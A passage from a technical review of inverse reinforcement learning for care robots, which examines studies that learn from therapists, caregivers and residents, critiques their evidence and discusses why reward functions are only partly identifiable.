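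Recent work combines the two traditions. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey describes a method by Oğuz and Bray (2026) that also avoids the inner loop, allows neural-network rewards and makes estimation up to a thousand times faster. A 2025 method called GLADIUS learns the reward from recorded transitions without estimating the transition probabilities. It is guaranteed to reach the best solution if its networks can represent the true values. Rawat and Rust point out that such methods still assume the demonstrator knew the real odds of each outcome. A caregiver who avoids the short route because they wrongly believe the rug is slippery would look like someone who dislikes that route.

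The Google Maps application shows that computation need not limit maximum entropy-style inference when there are enough demonstrations, but road networks may be unusually easy. Rawat and Rust give two reasons for the success of a study that applied AIRL to taxi trips in Shanghai: each turn on a road network leads where the driver expects, and the researchers only wanted to reproduce the kind of trips they had observed. A robot handing someone a mug can't count on the first condition, because the person might reach out for it. The second stops holding as soon as an armchair is moved, because the robot then has to act in a room that differs from the one in the demonstrations.

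## Learning how therapists and caregivers give help

When a therapist or caregiver gives the demonstrations, the inferred reward function describes a way of giving help. In the mug example, it would capture how the caregiver weighs time against closeness to another person's face.

Much of a therapist's skill is in knowing when not to help. A patient who gets stuck in a memory exercise would finish sooner if the therapist pointed to the answer, but would get no practice. The right amount of help depends on the patient, the point in the exercise and how the last few attempts went. Therapists make this judgment routinely, but few could write it down as a formula, so learning it from their demonstrations is a natural use for IRL.

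### How CARESSER learns from a therapist

In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella and colleagues (2022) taught a robot to support people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment through a number-sorting exercise. The patient has a board with 15 numbered tokens and must place five of them in the top row in the right order, for example odd numbers from highest to lowest.

The researchers first watched a therapist run such exercises with 11 patients. They and the clinic's staff then agreed on seven levels of help. At level 0, the helper only reminds patients that it is their turn. At level 1, the helper encourages them. At level 2, the helper reminds them of the rule, a level the researchers added because patients with dementia often forgot what they were supposed to do. At levels 3, 4 and 5, the helper points out the right row, area and token, respectively, and at level 6 the helper hands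 the token over.

Getting from a therapist's behaviour to a robot's policy takes six steps:

1. The therapist fills in a questionnaire about the patient, scoring from 0 to 5 how likely various events are, such as a correct move on the first attempt.
2. The therapist runs six sessions with the patient. An electronic board records every move, and an experimenter labels the level of help.
3. The answers and recordings go into two Bayesian networks, which store the probabilities linking a few variables. The therapist's network gives the probability of each level of help, given the stage of the exercise and the number of attempts. The patient's network gives the probability of a correct move, a wrong move or a timeout, given the same information and the help on offer.
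4. A simulator called GOAL plays the two networks against each other and saves the resulting episodes.
5. Causal entropy IRL treats these episodes as demonstrations and looks for a reward function whose policy matches their average feature counts.
6. A planning algorithm turns the reward function into a policy for the robot.

After each session between robot and patient, the program updates the networks and repeats the last three steps. This fits into a break of a few minutes because the MDP is small. It has 36 states, which combine three stages of the exercise, four attempts and three outcomes of the last move, and its actions are the seven levels of help. Each patient has a separate reward function, which uses five features: distance to the goal, number of attempts, level of help, the patient's move and the patient's reaction time.

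The simulator is used because real demonstrations are scarce. Patients averaged 11.55 attempts per session with the therapist, so six sessions give about 70 recorded moves per patient. There are 252 combinations of state and help level, so many never come up.

Simulated demonstrations, however, add assumptions. The therapist's network leaves out the outcome of the last move, so the simulated therapist reacts the same way to a wrong token as to a timeout. By default, the simulated therapist also always gives the most probable level of help. In the mug illustration, this default would turn a caregiver who takes route B on 8 of 10 trips into one who takes it on all 10. The maximum entropy estimate of w_c − w_t, which was 0.693 for the original trips, would then have no finite value.

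GOAL also contains a rule that the researchers wrote. If the simulated patient does much better than the real patient did with the therapist, the simulated therapist sometimes gives less help, and if the patient does much worse, it sometimes gives more. This is meant to keep performance steady, on the theory that people learn best when a task is neither too easy nor too hard. The rule may be good clinical practice, but the algorithm didn't infer it from the therapist. The researchers therefore wrote part of the reward function indirectly, by changing the demonstrations it is learned from.

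### What happened with 22 patients

Twenty-two patients completed the study, 12 with mild dementia and 10 with mild cognitive impairment, with a mean age of 74. Each did six sessions with the therapist and, about a week later, six with the robot, which had an arm for moving tokens and a screen for a face. The therapist sat behind the patient and rated his agreement with the robot's help from 1 to 5. His average ratings for the six sessions were 3.51, 4.13, 4.38, 4.46, 4.78 and 4.77.

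| Measure | With the therapist | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per session (fewer is better) | 11.55 | 9.42 |
| Standard deviation of attempts across sessions | 2.34 | 1.73 |
| Share of help at levels 3 to 6 | 41% | 34% |
| Mental demand, out of 10 | 5.15 | 6.27 |
| Effort, out of 10 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Frustration, out of 10 | 2.61 | 2.32 |
| Overall workload, out of 10 | 4.48 | 4.83 |

The patients made fewer mistakes with the robot, even though it gave less specific hints, but they found the exercise more demanding. The differences in attempts, steadiness, mental demand, effort and overall workload were statistically significant, while the difference in frustration was not. Andriella and colleagues interpret the extra effort as a sign that the robot was challenging people appropriately. It could also mean that the robot was hard to follow. Staff noticed that it usually spoke too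 fast for the patients and that its voice made it harder to understand.

The rise in the ratings is weaker evidence for reward inference than it looks. Only the first session used a policy learned purely from the therapist, and that session scored 3.51. After that, the robot's own sessions fed into the networks, with a weight of 0.6 on the newest one. By the sixth session, the therapist's original sessions have a direct weight of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. He still influences the robot indirectly, because its early choices came from his. But the improvement from 3.51 to 4.77 probably came more from the rule for keeping performance steady than from his demonstrations.

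The same man was also the only demonstrator and rater, and he had helped design the robot's behaviour. He didn't know the hypotheses, which reduces the risk of bias, but he may have got used to the robot. There was no comparison group in which the robot kept its first policy for all six sessions. A different therapist might also have rated the same behaviour lower.

The comparison with the human therapist has other problems. The robot always came second, so the patients had already practised. The researchers consider a practice effect unlikely because the patients had poor memories and the numbers changed every time. This is only partly convincing, since someone can get used to the board and the rule without remembering the numbers. The electronic board also gave the robot the solution, an advantage unrelated to its reward function. In the earlier observations, the therapist had trouble finding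 the right tokens on a board that faced the patient, and showed fatigue and boredom after about two hours.

A robot with a simple fixed rule, such as giving one more level of help after each mistake, might therefore have beaten him too. The study didn't test this, or whether IRL was needed. The therapist's network in step 3 is already a policy, so the robot could have followed it directly, as in behavioural cloning. Inferring a reward and planning with it could do better, because the planner accounts for the patient's own chances of success, but a direct comparison is needed to find out.

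Two further claims rest on thin evidence:

- **The simulator predicts patients accurately.** It predicted 10.68 attempts per session with the robot, and the real figure was 9.42. The difference was not significant (p = 0.17), but with 22 patients a gap of this size would often miss significance even if it were real.
- **The robot personalised its help more than the therapist did.** Its policies differed more from patient to patient than his did. That could be personalisation, but policies estimated from a few dozen moves would also differ by chance.

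The robot used the therapist's average waiting time instead of learning when to help. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025) mention in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* that an earlier exercise robot, which learned from real sessions, also struggled with timing. Timing matters a lot in a memory exercise because a hint that comes five seconds early can spoil an attempt that was about to succeed.

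CARESSER shows that the whole pipeline can run in a day-care centre with real patients, which few IRL studies have shown. It remains unclear how much the inferred reward contributed.

### Teaching routines from demonstrations

Applied behaviour analysis is a highly structured way of teaching that therapists often use with autistic children. The teacher gives a cue, waits for a response, prompts the child if needed, praises a correct response and ends the session. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations*, Hussein, Begum and Petrik (2019) used IRL to learn two of these routines, one for answering a greeting and one for naming an object.

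The robot can't be sure whether the child has responded. For the greeting, it has to judge from gaze, speech and hand gestures, all of which it can misread. This makes the task a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the robot keeps a probability for each possible state. The POMDP has two states, compliant and non-compliant, and four actions: give the cue, prompt, praise or stop.

The researchers first wrote three reward functions by hand. The simplest gave 1 point for finishing correctly and 0 for everything else. The resulting policy never prompted anyone and matched the demonstrator's actions 75% of the time. Adding small penalties for wrong actions raised the match to 85%, and using much larger ones, such as −60 for praising a child who hadn't responded, raised it to 91%. The teaching protocol provides no basis for choosing a penalty of 60 over one of 20.

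IRL for POMDPs takes a lot of computation, so Hussein and colleagues used a shortcut. For the greeting, they assumed the robot read every cue correctly, which turned the POMDP into an ordinary MDP with eight states, one for each combination of the three cues. They applied Ng and Russell's linear program to this MDP and used the resulting reward in the POMDP. In tests with four new participants, the robot chose the correct action 100% of the time for greetings and 90% for object naming, compared with 91.6% and 85% for the best hand-written reward. Two existing IRL methods for POMDPs did worse than the hand-written reward because they allowed praise only when the robot was almost certain of a response, so their policies kept prompting people who had already answered.

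These differences are small. All the object-naming scores are multiples of 25%, which fits four participants at each of five steps. If so, the difference between 90% and 85% is one correct action out of 20 (18 versus 17).

The demonstrations also came from a remote-controlled robot interacting with six college students who didn't have autism. Since the routine has a fixed script, the algorithm mainly recovered an existing written protocol. The demonstrations contain little of the judgement an experienced teacher shows when a child looks away, repeats the question or gives half an answer.

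### Coaching exercise

A robot that coaches exercise needs to know what a good repetition looks like, both to demonstrate it and to judge the patient's attempts. Gesel, LaRoche and colleagues used inverse optimal control to learn this from one therapist, who performed four shoulder exercises in front of motion-capture cameras (*Learning to Optimize Control Policies and Evaluate Reproduction Performance from Human Demonstrations*). The learned function describes the movement the therapist wants to see but doesn't cover when to step in.

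They assume that the therapist minimises a weighted sum of costs for position, direction, curvature, kinetic energy and effort. The algorithm finds the weights with the usual IRL loop, but the inner step, finding the cheapest movement under the current weights, is a quadratic program. Computers solve such problems quickly, and nobody has to divide the joint angles into a grid of states. The robot then scores an attempt as follows:

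penalty = cost of the patient's movement / cost of the model's best movement

A score near 1 means that the patient did about as well as the model, and higher scores are worse.

Gesel and colleagues trained the models on three demonstrations and tested them on three correct and three faulty ones. The faulty movements received clearly higher penalties. A statistical model that learned only the typical shape of the movement also penalized the faulty movements clearly more, although its scores for the correct ones were more spread out. The stronger argument for learning the costs is that the robot can examine each one separately. If most of the penalty in a lateral raise comes from direction, the robot can tell the patient that the arm is drifting off course. It can also slow its own demonstration to stay within its joint speed limits without changing the shape of the movement.

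The experiment included no patients. The same therapist performed the training movements, the correct "patient" movements and the faulty ones. The best movement for someone with a stiff shoulder differs from the therapist's, so a cost function learned from the therapist could penalise patients for the impairment being treated.

Bettosi and colleagues took a different approach, with a hand-written reward. Their robot decides how many repetitions to ask for in each set. They recruited 33 participants, almost all of them physiotherapists or occupational therapists, to play patients at various stages of recovery. From 63 sessions and 5,187 repetitions, they built a simulated patient, and a reinforcement learning algorithm practised on it with this reward:

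R = 0.8 × (repetitions done / repetitions possible)² + 0.2 × (1 − (exertion − 3)² / α)

The patient rates their own exertion on a 10-point scale, where 3 is moderate. The constant α, which is 3 for ratings from 3 to 8, controls how quickly the reward falls as the rating moves away from 3. The trained policy averaged 13.8 of 18 possible points per simulated session.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward favours pushing a patient slightly too hard over asking for slightly too little. If a patient can do 10 repetitions and the robot asks for 9, the first term falls by 0.15. If the robot pushes the patient to an exertion of 4, the second term falls by only 0.07. A physiotherapist might agree with this preference for a patient with a healing fracture but disagree for one recovering from a stroke.

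IRL could estimate this trade-off from the number of repetitions that physiotherapists set, but the 63 recorded sessions contain no decisions that clinicians made as therapists. The clinicians, who averaged almost ten years of relevant experience, played the patients, and the researchers chose the number of repetitions.

### Learning the movements of care without a reward

For hands-on care, researchers more often copy what the caregiver does. *iART* (2023) trains a neural network to reproduce a therapist's physical assistance from a single two-minute task in which the patient follows a moving target path. *Contact-aware multi-skill learning framework with hybrid force-motion control* builds a library of massage strokes from therapists' demonstrations and stores them as movement primitives, compact descriptions of a motion's shape that a robot can adapt to new start and end points.

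The Georgia Tech home study, *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, also uses movement primitives, but so far it is a protocol without results. The plan is to recruit professionals and relatives, friends or neighbours who care for older adults, none of whom have a background in robotics or computer science. They will teach a pair of robot arms by moving them by hand, over up to three visits to a house that the university uses for research. Only one of the two groups will start with a training visit. Both groups will then get automatic feedback, including replays on the real robot and in augmented reality, and participants will invent their own tasks on the last visit.

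The study should show whether caregivers can teach a robot without an expert present, which they would also need to do for any home use of IRL. It won't show what the caregivers were trying to achieve, because a movement primitive, like a cloned policy, doesn't contain the reward weights w_t and w_c needed to plan a new route.

*High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* presents 128 detailed recordings of three clinicians washing six able-bodied people aged 22 to 31. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure sensors each. When they used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand steadying the person, and the wiping hand pressed much less. The people being washed also moved a lot, sometimes in response to the washing.

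The researchers transferred some of the back-washing movements to a soft robotic hand and tried them on a mannequin, at a twentieth of the original speed. When the robot replayed the movement without correction, it pressed much harder than the clinician had. It came closer when it adjusted its position until the total pressure matched the recording, but the pressure was still in the wrong places on the hand. The researchers say the system is not ready for use on people, mainly because it can't track a moving body quickly enough.

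Someone could run IRL on recordings like these, for example to estimate how a clinician weighs thorough cleaning against discomfort. This would probably be difficult, because the pressures in gentle washing were so low, in several cases below the sensors' minimum of 0.04 newtons, that the researchers could hardly distinguish them from noise. Gentle contact probably matters a lot to the person being washed, but a reward learned from these recordings could hardly take it into account.

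### Care robots on sale

No maker of a care robot on sale appears to have published an account of using IRL. ElliQ, a talking companion for older people who live alone, is a useful example because a fair amount of material about it is public. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, describes a system that remembers a person's preferences, relationships and routines and works towards defined goals. The Robot Report describes safety layers that start with the built-in guardrails of commercial large language models. In *Building a Companion*, Berlinger et al. (2026) analysed documents written by and for the development team and found guiding principles based on the team's decisions about the robot's character and behaviour.

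This evidence suggests that people chose and wrote down the goals, which are combined with a memory of each user. ElliQ or another product could still use IRL, since companies often keep their training methods private. But the published evidence for learning a reward from therapists or caregivers comes from research prototypes, and in the studies above only CARESSER tried such a reward with patients.

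## Learning the wishes of the person being helped

The person receiving help may want something different from what a therapist's demonstrations show, and a robot can try to infer those wishes by observing that person instead. Recording daily life takes up nobody's time, since people cook, exercise and move around their homes anyway, but the recordings are harder to interpret than a therapist's deliberate demonstrations. What people do at home depends on what they can manage and what others have told them to do, as well as on what they want.

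Predicting what a person will choose, detecting a change in their choices and knowing what they want are different tasks that are easy to confuse. In the mug illustration, suppose the seated resident tells the caregiver which way to come, and on 8 of 10 days she chooses route B, which keeps the mug away from her face. A robot can predict route B for tomorrow by counting her past choices. If she then asks for route A all week, the robot can also detect the change by counting. But it can't tell from the counts whether she has stopped minding the hot mug or has become too thirsty to wait for route B, which takes longer.

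Researchers can check a prediction about the person being helped against what she does next, and a detected change against independent evidence such as a diagnosis. To check a claim about her wishes, they need evidence other than the behaviour it was inferred from, such as her own opinion of what the robot does for her.

### Separating lasting preferences from the task

Someone who dislikes bending down will avoid it while stretching, cooking and picking up the post. Ordinary IRL either learns a new reward for each task, and so relearns this dislike every time, or fits one complicated reward to everything, which takes far more data. Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, proposed observational repeated IRL (ORIRL) as a middle way. It splits the reward weights for task i into two parts:

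wᵢ = θ + kᵢRᵢ

Here θ represents the lasting preferences that the person brings to every task. Rᵢ is the reward for task i itself, such as a point for finishing the neck stretches a therapist advised, and the robot already has it. The number kᵢ measures how much this person cares about task i compared with those preferences. The robot has to infer θ and every kᵢ by watching the person.

The idea builds on *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Amin, Jiang and Singh, where the reward is θ + R and the robot knows R completely. In one version, the robot chooses the tasks and can then identify θ. In another, the robot attempts tasks while the person supervises. Whenever the robot makes a serious mistake, the person has to notice it, recreate the situation and demonstrate the best way to continue. Woodworth (2020) argues in *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*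 that many users couldn't do this and may not know what is best for a robot whose body differs from theirs. If the robot knows R completely, it must also know in advance how motivated each person is.

The mug example shows why kᵢ matters. Let the task reward be −1 for every move, and let θ contain only the resident's dislike of closeness, w_c. Route A is then worth −4k − 2w_c and route B is worth −6k, so she prefers B when w_c is greater than k. Suppose she asks for route B when the mug holds tea, and route A when it holds a hot drink with a painkiller in it. If k is 1 for both errands, her choice for the tea implies w_c ≥ 1 and her choice for the painkiller implies w_c ≤ 1, so she would have to be indifferent between the routes. With a separate k for each errand, her choices have a more natural explanation, which is that she dislikes having the mug near her face but dislikes waiting for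 pain relief more.

Woodworth and colleagues find θ and the kᵢ by adapting the maximum-margin method with slack. They minimise

‖θ‖² + b‖K − d‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to, for every task i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

(θ + kᵢRᵢ) · μ(πᵢ*) ≥ (θ + kᵢRᵢ) · μ(πᵢ) + m(πᵢ*, πᵢ) − ξᵢ

Here πᵢ* is the observed behaviour, and the feature expectations μ, the slack ξᵢ and the growing margin m work as in maximum margin planning. The constants b and C weight the second and third terms.

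The second term is new. K is the list of all the kᵢ, and the term pulls each of them towards a positive constant d, which Woodworth's thesis sets to 1. Without it, the program could often meet the margins by making the kᵢ very large without penalty. The term also builds in the assumption that people generally want to complete their tasks. Woodworth acknowledges this and limits the thesis to people who want help.

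There is one constraint for every possible policy, far too many to list, so the algorithm adds them gradually in a loop like Abbeel and Ng's.

For the two errands, with a margin of 1 and b, C and d all equal to 1, the solution is w_c = 0.67, k = 0.17 for the tea and k = 1.17 for the painkiller. Suppose the caregiver then brings a mug of soup, which the robot has never seen. The robot can reuse w_c, but it has no k for soup. If it falls back on the default of 1, it predicts route A, because 1 is greater than 0.67. That prediction is wrong if the resident is as relaxed about soup as about tea.

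The robot must also know which task the person is doing and what counts as success. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) criticises ORIRL for still assuming perfect knowledge of the task reward. That assumption is reasonable for a prescribed stretching exercise, but less so for cooking dinner, where people disagree about what makes a good dinner.

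### Four students and an exercise robot

Woodworth and colleagues tested ORIRL with exercises meant to prevent repetitive strain injury. They recruited three women and one man, aged 20 to 24, most of them students who spent much of the day sitting at a computer. None reported a health condition that would affect their participation. Each did about two ten-minute sessions a day from Monday to Friday, or roughly ten in total.

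The robot was a screen on a wheeled, height-adjustable stand. It greeted the participant, showed written advice from a physical therapist, and offered 16 exercises, two for each of eight parts of the body, one done standing and the other sitting or lying down. The advice came in six sets, for problems such as rounded shoulders or wrist tension, and each set had its own Rᵢ. Participants could ignore the advice, so the robot had a reason to estimate kᵢ. With no experimenter in the room, the robot recorded which exercises they chose, how long they spent on them, and whether they stood.

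The researchers could not measure anyone's true θ. θ is a list of weights on constructed features, such as the number of times the person has exercised each muscle group so far and the square of that number. No participant could have stated these weights, so the researchers tested how well the inferred weights predicted behaviour. They trained the algorithm on a person's first n sessions and had it predict the timing of the next one. The error fell as n grew, with diminishing returns.

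They also reported that θ barely changed after the algorithm's sixth iteration, and that the recorded choices became more probable under the inferred reward over the iterations. Both results are weaker evidence. The first compares θ with the algorithm's own final estimate, which could be wrong. The second starts from a random policy, which is easy to improve on, and appears to use the same sessions the algorithm learned from.

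Even the test on new sessions was fairly easy. The robot ended each session after ten minutes, which limited how much the total time could vary. The researchers also didn't compare their predictions with a simple rule, such as predicting the average of the previous sessions.

ORIRL inferred some wishes, such as that one participant preferred to stand and liked back exercises. The researchers could have checked this by asking, since people can say whether they like back exercises even if they can't state a weight on a squared muscle count. They report no such check, so the study tested ORIRL's predictions but not whether it had inferred the participants' wishes correctly.

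A test with four healthy young adults is enough to show that the method runs on real people's choices, without anyone correcting the robot. This was new, because Amin and colleagues had tested repeated IRL only in simulation, with artificial experts who behaved exactly as the model assumed. But the study was too small to show how much people differ and, at one week, too short to show that a preference lasts. A wrong guess about a student's favourite stretch also does no harm, so the stakes were low.

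All four people in the exercise study could presumably do every exercise, so they skipped exercises by choice. This is the study's biggest gap for care, where someone with a stiff shoulder may skip arm raises because they hurt. Woodworth points out in the thesis that an inability and a dislike usually lead to the same predictions, so a robot that only has to predict can ignore the difference. But a robot that stops offering arm raises without telling anyone could hide a problem that the therapist needs to know about. Woodworth suggests that the robot could ask the person to try the movement and explain why it matters. The study didn't include such requests.

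### Walking with a robotic knee

Since a wearer and a powered prosthesis share the work of each step, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Human-Robot Performance Objectives During Locomotion Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to infer a joint objective for both. They described it as a cost for each stride:

cost = ω₁ × (peak error)² + ω₂ × (duration error)²

The peak error is the difference between the knee's peak angle and a target angle, and the duration error is the corresponding difference in timing. IRL has to find the weights ω₁ and ω₂.

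Three people without disabilities wore the robotic knee on an adapter and walked on a treadmill at 0.6 metres per second under two conditions. In one, they simply walked. In the other, a dot on a screen showed how long they stood on the prosthetic side, and they tried to keep it level with a bar marking a comfortable time they had chosen. In each condition, a reinforcement learning program first tuned the knee's 12 settings until the walking stayed close to the target. After a break, each person walked for at least 120 more strides. The researchers recorded these strides and ran IRL on the phase in which the prosthetic leg carries the body alone.

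| Change with the screen | Wearer 1 | Wearer 2 | Wearer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak error feature | −64.5% | −32.7% | −34.8% |
| Duration error feature | −38.3% | −41.5% | −32.8% |
| Ratio of weights, ω₁/ω₂ | −41.9% | −29.2% | −27.5% |

Peak error had the larger weight throughout, but timing gained relative importance for all three wearers once the screen drew their attention to it. The design is sensible because the researchers changed the goal themselves and so knew which way the weights should move. IRL detected the change, though the test included only three people.

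It is much less clear that the weights describe the wearer's wishes. The program tuned the knee separately for each condition, so some of the shift may have come from the machine. The researchers also set the standard of good walking, since the algorithm treated their target as the optimal movement and looked for the weights that best separated the recorded strides from it.

The same study also used inverse optimal control, but only in simulation. This method can calculate the weights directly, but first needs a linear model of how the person and the knee move together. Liu and colleagues fitted such models to simulated walking, with average fit rates of 71% and 73.8% for two simulated wearers. They couldn't simulate a person's reaction to a screen, so they changed the damping of the knee instead. For the first simulated wearer, raising the damping from 0.08 to 0.14 cut the ratio of the weights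 by 45.7%. For the second, lowering it from 0.11 to 0.107 cut the ratio by 3.17%.

The first simulated wearer's ratio changed slightly more than any real wearer's did. Since a simulated wearer has no wishes, the inferred weights can shift a lot when only the mechanics change. The weights may still help engineers tune a knee, and the simulations also gave information about stability that would be hard to get from people. But the cost function includes only two movement errors, so it leaves out pain, tiredness and fear of falling, and the researchers acknowledge that "we do not know all the aspects that a user cares about".

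### Habits around the home

*Personalizing a Service Robot by Learning Human Habits from Behavioral Footprints* (Li and Meng, 2015), an early study of household habits, did ask the occupant. A small mobile robot monitored a home in Hong Kong for seven days in July. It recorded the reading on a thermometer, the states of a door and the air-conditioner switch, and whether the occupant was there. It took the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind and rain from a weather website.

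The robot learned from the changes a person made in the home, which the researchers called behavioural footprints. If the occupant came in and changed nothing, the robot treated the state of the home as agreeable, but if the occupant turned on the air conditioning, it treated the earlier state as disagreeable. It then used a maximum-margin method to search for a reward function that separated the two kinds of state. The robot had no hand, so the researchers carried out its chosen actions.

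Researchers compared the reward function with a plain record of what the occupant had done in each situation. The two were about equally good at predicting whether the occupant would rate a state as agreeable. The reward function was much better at choosing actions, because the record gave no guidance in new situations.

The occupant's verdicts make this a small but real test of learning what someone wants, at least for room temperature. Its main weakness for care is that it counts doing nothing as approval. A resident who can't easily get up to reach the switch would seem content with a room that is far too hot. Data from one week in July also can't show what the same person wants in winter.

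Lin and Cook (2020), in *Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, focused more on health than on service. They used motion and door sensors in eight single-resident homes and divided the floor plans into grids. At each step, a resident could stay in the same cell or move to one of the eight around it. They then used IRL to estimate weights for 14 features, covering how long residents stayed in various places and how active they were there.

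These weights changed over the months. Residents with cognitive decline were less likely than healthy residents to behave the same way at the end of the recording as at the start. A classifier using the weights predicted the diagnosis with an accuracy of 0.84. This is good evidence that the weights carry information about change, because the diagnoses came from outside the sensor data. But the study had only eight residents, so the accuracy could be quite different in new homes. Lin and Cook call the weights preferences, but a resident who starts pacing at night may not want to be up.

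### Flagging unusual activity

If a reward function captures someone's routine, a sudden run of low rewards might be a warning sign. Akbari and Sartipi developed this idea in *A Model for Detecting Abnormality in Activities of Daily Living Sequences* (2024) and a longer paper that followed. The system learns from two to three months of sensor records. Its state is the person's last ten activities, with the length and time of day of each, and its action is the next activity, such as a short meal at night. A neural network gives each possible next activity a number, which the researchers call a reward. If the activity that follows scores below a threshold, the system flags it.

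Despite the name, this is closer to behavioural cloning than to IRL. The researchers train the network to predict the next activity and never compute what behaviour a candidate reward would lead to. For a noisily rational person, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so the network's outputs are at best Q values shifted by an unknown amount in each state. Getting a reward from them would take a further calculation. This may not matter for an alarm, but it affects how to interpret a low score. A day when a grandchild visits and lunch is two hours late would score low because it is improbable, even though the resident may have enjoyed it more than any other day that month.

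The 2024 paper used records from two residents of a university's smart apartment. In *Modeling behavioral deviations in ADLs using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Akbari and Sartipi (2025) say they used seven months of records from a woman living at home. However, both papers report the same count for each activity and the same score at each threshold. The counts add up to 1,231 activities, but the 2025 paper gives a total of 6,477. It is therefore unclear which household the 2025 results describe.

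Neither dataset came with known health events, so the researchers created abnormal sequences. In the 2025 version, they altered 10% of the sequences. Of these, they changed the length of activities by up to 90% in half, swapped two related activities, such as cooking and eating, in 30%, and shuffled everything in 20%. They then generated more abnormal sequences to balance the two groups.

The system caught 81% of the abnormal sequences, and 72% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for a recurrent neural network (LSTM) and 0.69 for the language model BERT. Its ROC-AUC was 0.90, meaning it ranked a random abnormal sequence as more suspicious than a random normal one about 90% of the time.

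A smaller share of the alarms would be correct in a real home, where most sequences are normal. If half the test sequences were normal, a system that caught 81% of the abnormal ones, with 72% of its alarms correct, also flagged about 31% of the normal ones. The woman's record has about 30 activities a day, so she would set off around nine false alarms daily, and a family would soon stop paying attention to them.

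The study tested whether the system could detect artificial changes, not illness, and it wasn't designed to find out what the resident wanted. Detecting change doesn't require a reward function. *X-BCD* (2026) describes changes in the routines of people with mild cognitive impairment without using IRL. Changes in sleep stages and cooking were especially useful for distinguishing its two groups of participants. X-BCD hasn't yet had formal clinical validation.

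A reward inferred from daily activity can also miss a person's own wishes because it was learned from someone else. Liu, Thiamwong and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Policies with Offline and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Promoting Physical Activity*, used data from motion sensors worn by 134 people aged 61 to 89 in a fall-prevention trial. They treated participants with good balance and little fear of falling as experts, inferred a reward function from when these people stood up and moved around, and used it to work out when other participants should stand.

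This isn't evidence of what the other participants want, though it may turn out to be good health advice. The low-risk group may also stand more because they are fit, so copying their schedule might do less for someone with painful knees. The researchers hope to use the learned policy to design a trial that repeatedly randomises the help each person gets. If the trial randomises prompts to stand, it could show whether the prompts work, and if people keep ignoring them, that would be some evidence of what those people want.

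## Different reward functions behind the same behaviour

Suppose the resident in the mug illustration goes on choosing between the two routes for years, and keeps asking for route B on 8 days out of 10. With ten choices on record, the 95% interval for w_c − w_t ran from about −0.08 to 1.47. With a thousand choices it narrows to between 0.62 and 0.77, and with unlimited choices the difference is exactly 0.693. The robot then knows everything about how she chooses between these routes, but it still doesn't know w_t or w_c. At least three very different pairs of weights fit equally well:

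| w_t | w_c | Reward of route A | Reward of route B | Predicted share of B | Person the weights describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −1.386 | 0 | 80% | Doesn't mind delay, dislikes closeness |
| 1 | 1.693 | −7.386 | −6 | 80% | Dislikes delay and closeness |
| −1 | −0.307 | 4.614 | 6 | 80% | Likes delay and closeness |

In every row, B's reward is 1.386 higher than A's, and a noisily rational person's choices depend only on that difference. Someone with weights of −1 and −0.307 likes having a hot mug near her face, but usually picks B because she likes a delay even more. Her choices don't rule out this explanation, however far-fetched. The maximum entropy search started with both weights at zero and ended at w_t = −0.347, which also describes someone who enjoys waiting.

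### What more data can and cannot settle

A behavioural model assigns a policy to each reward function. The reward is identifiable under that model if different reward functions always lead to different policies. It is partially identifiable if several reward functions lead to the same policy, because even a perfect record of that policy is consistent with all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ambiguity can remain "even in the limit of infinite data".

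Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, split IRL into two problems. The first is to estimate the policy, which a robot can do by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. As the record grows, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities, provided every state keeps coming up. The second is to infer the reward from the policy, and more counting doesn't help with that. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why. If two rewards produce the same policy, they also produce any given record with the same probability, so no method that uses only such records can tell them apart.

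Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, a separate reward for each combination has nk unknown values. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent values, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n values remain free, one per state. CARESSER's memory exercise, for example, had 36 states and seven levels of help. Such a reward would have 252 unknowns, and perfect knowledge of the therapist's policy would provide 216 values, leaving 36 free.

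CARESSER reduced the problem by building its reward from five features. Rawat and Rust describe assumptions of this kind as a common remedy, but the assumptions don't always work. The mug reward, for example, has only two weights, and the resident's choices still determine only the difference between them.

### Four changes that can leave behaviour the same

The simplest change is to replace the whole reward with a constant. In an endless task, this makes every policy optimal, just as the all-zero reward does. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a person with a constant reward may therefore happen to behave exactly like someone with strong preferences. An algorithm that always recognised indifferent people would have to misread some people who do have preferences, so they don't require an algorithm to identify constant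 rewards. The problem is smaller if the person is noisily rational. In an endless task, such a person would choose every action with equal probability under a constant reward, so unequal probabilities rule out a constant reward.

A second change is to multiply the reward by a positive number, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. This doesn't affect what an optimal person does, but it does affect what a noisily rational person does. If the robot knew the resident's β, which measures how reliably she picks the better option, then doubling both weights would mean she chooses B 94% of the time instead of 80%. But if β is unknown, her choices fix only the product of β and w_c − w_t, so the robot can't tell a mild preference that she follows carefully from a strong one that she follows carelessly.

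Potential shaping is less obvious. Andrew Ng and colleagues described it in 1999 as a way to adjust a reward without changing which policies are best. It gives each state s a credit, Φ(s), and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

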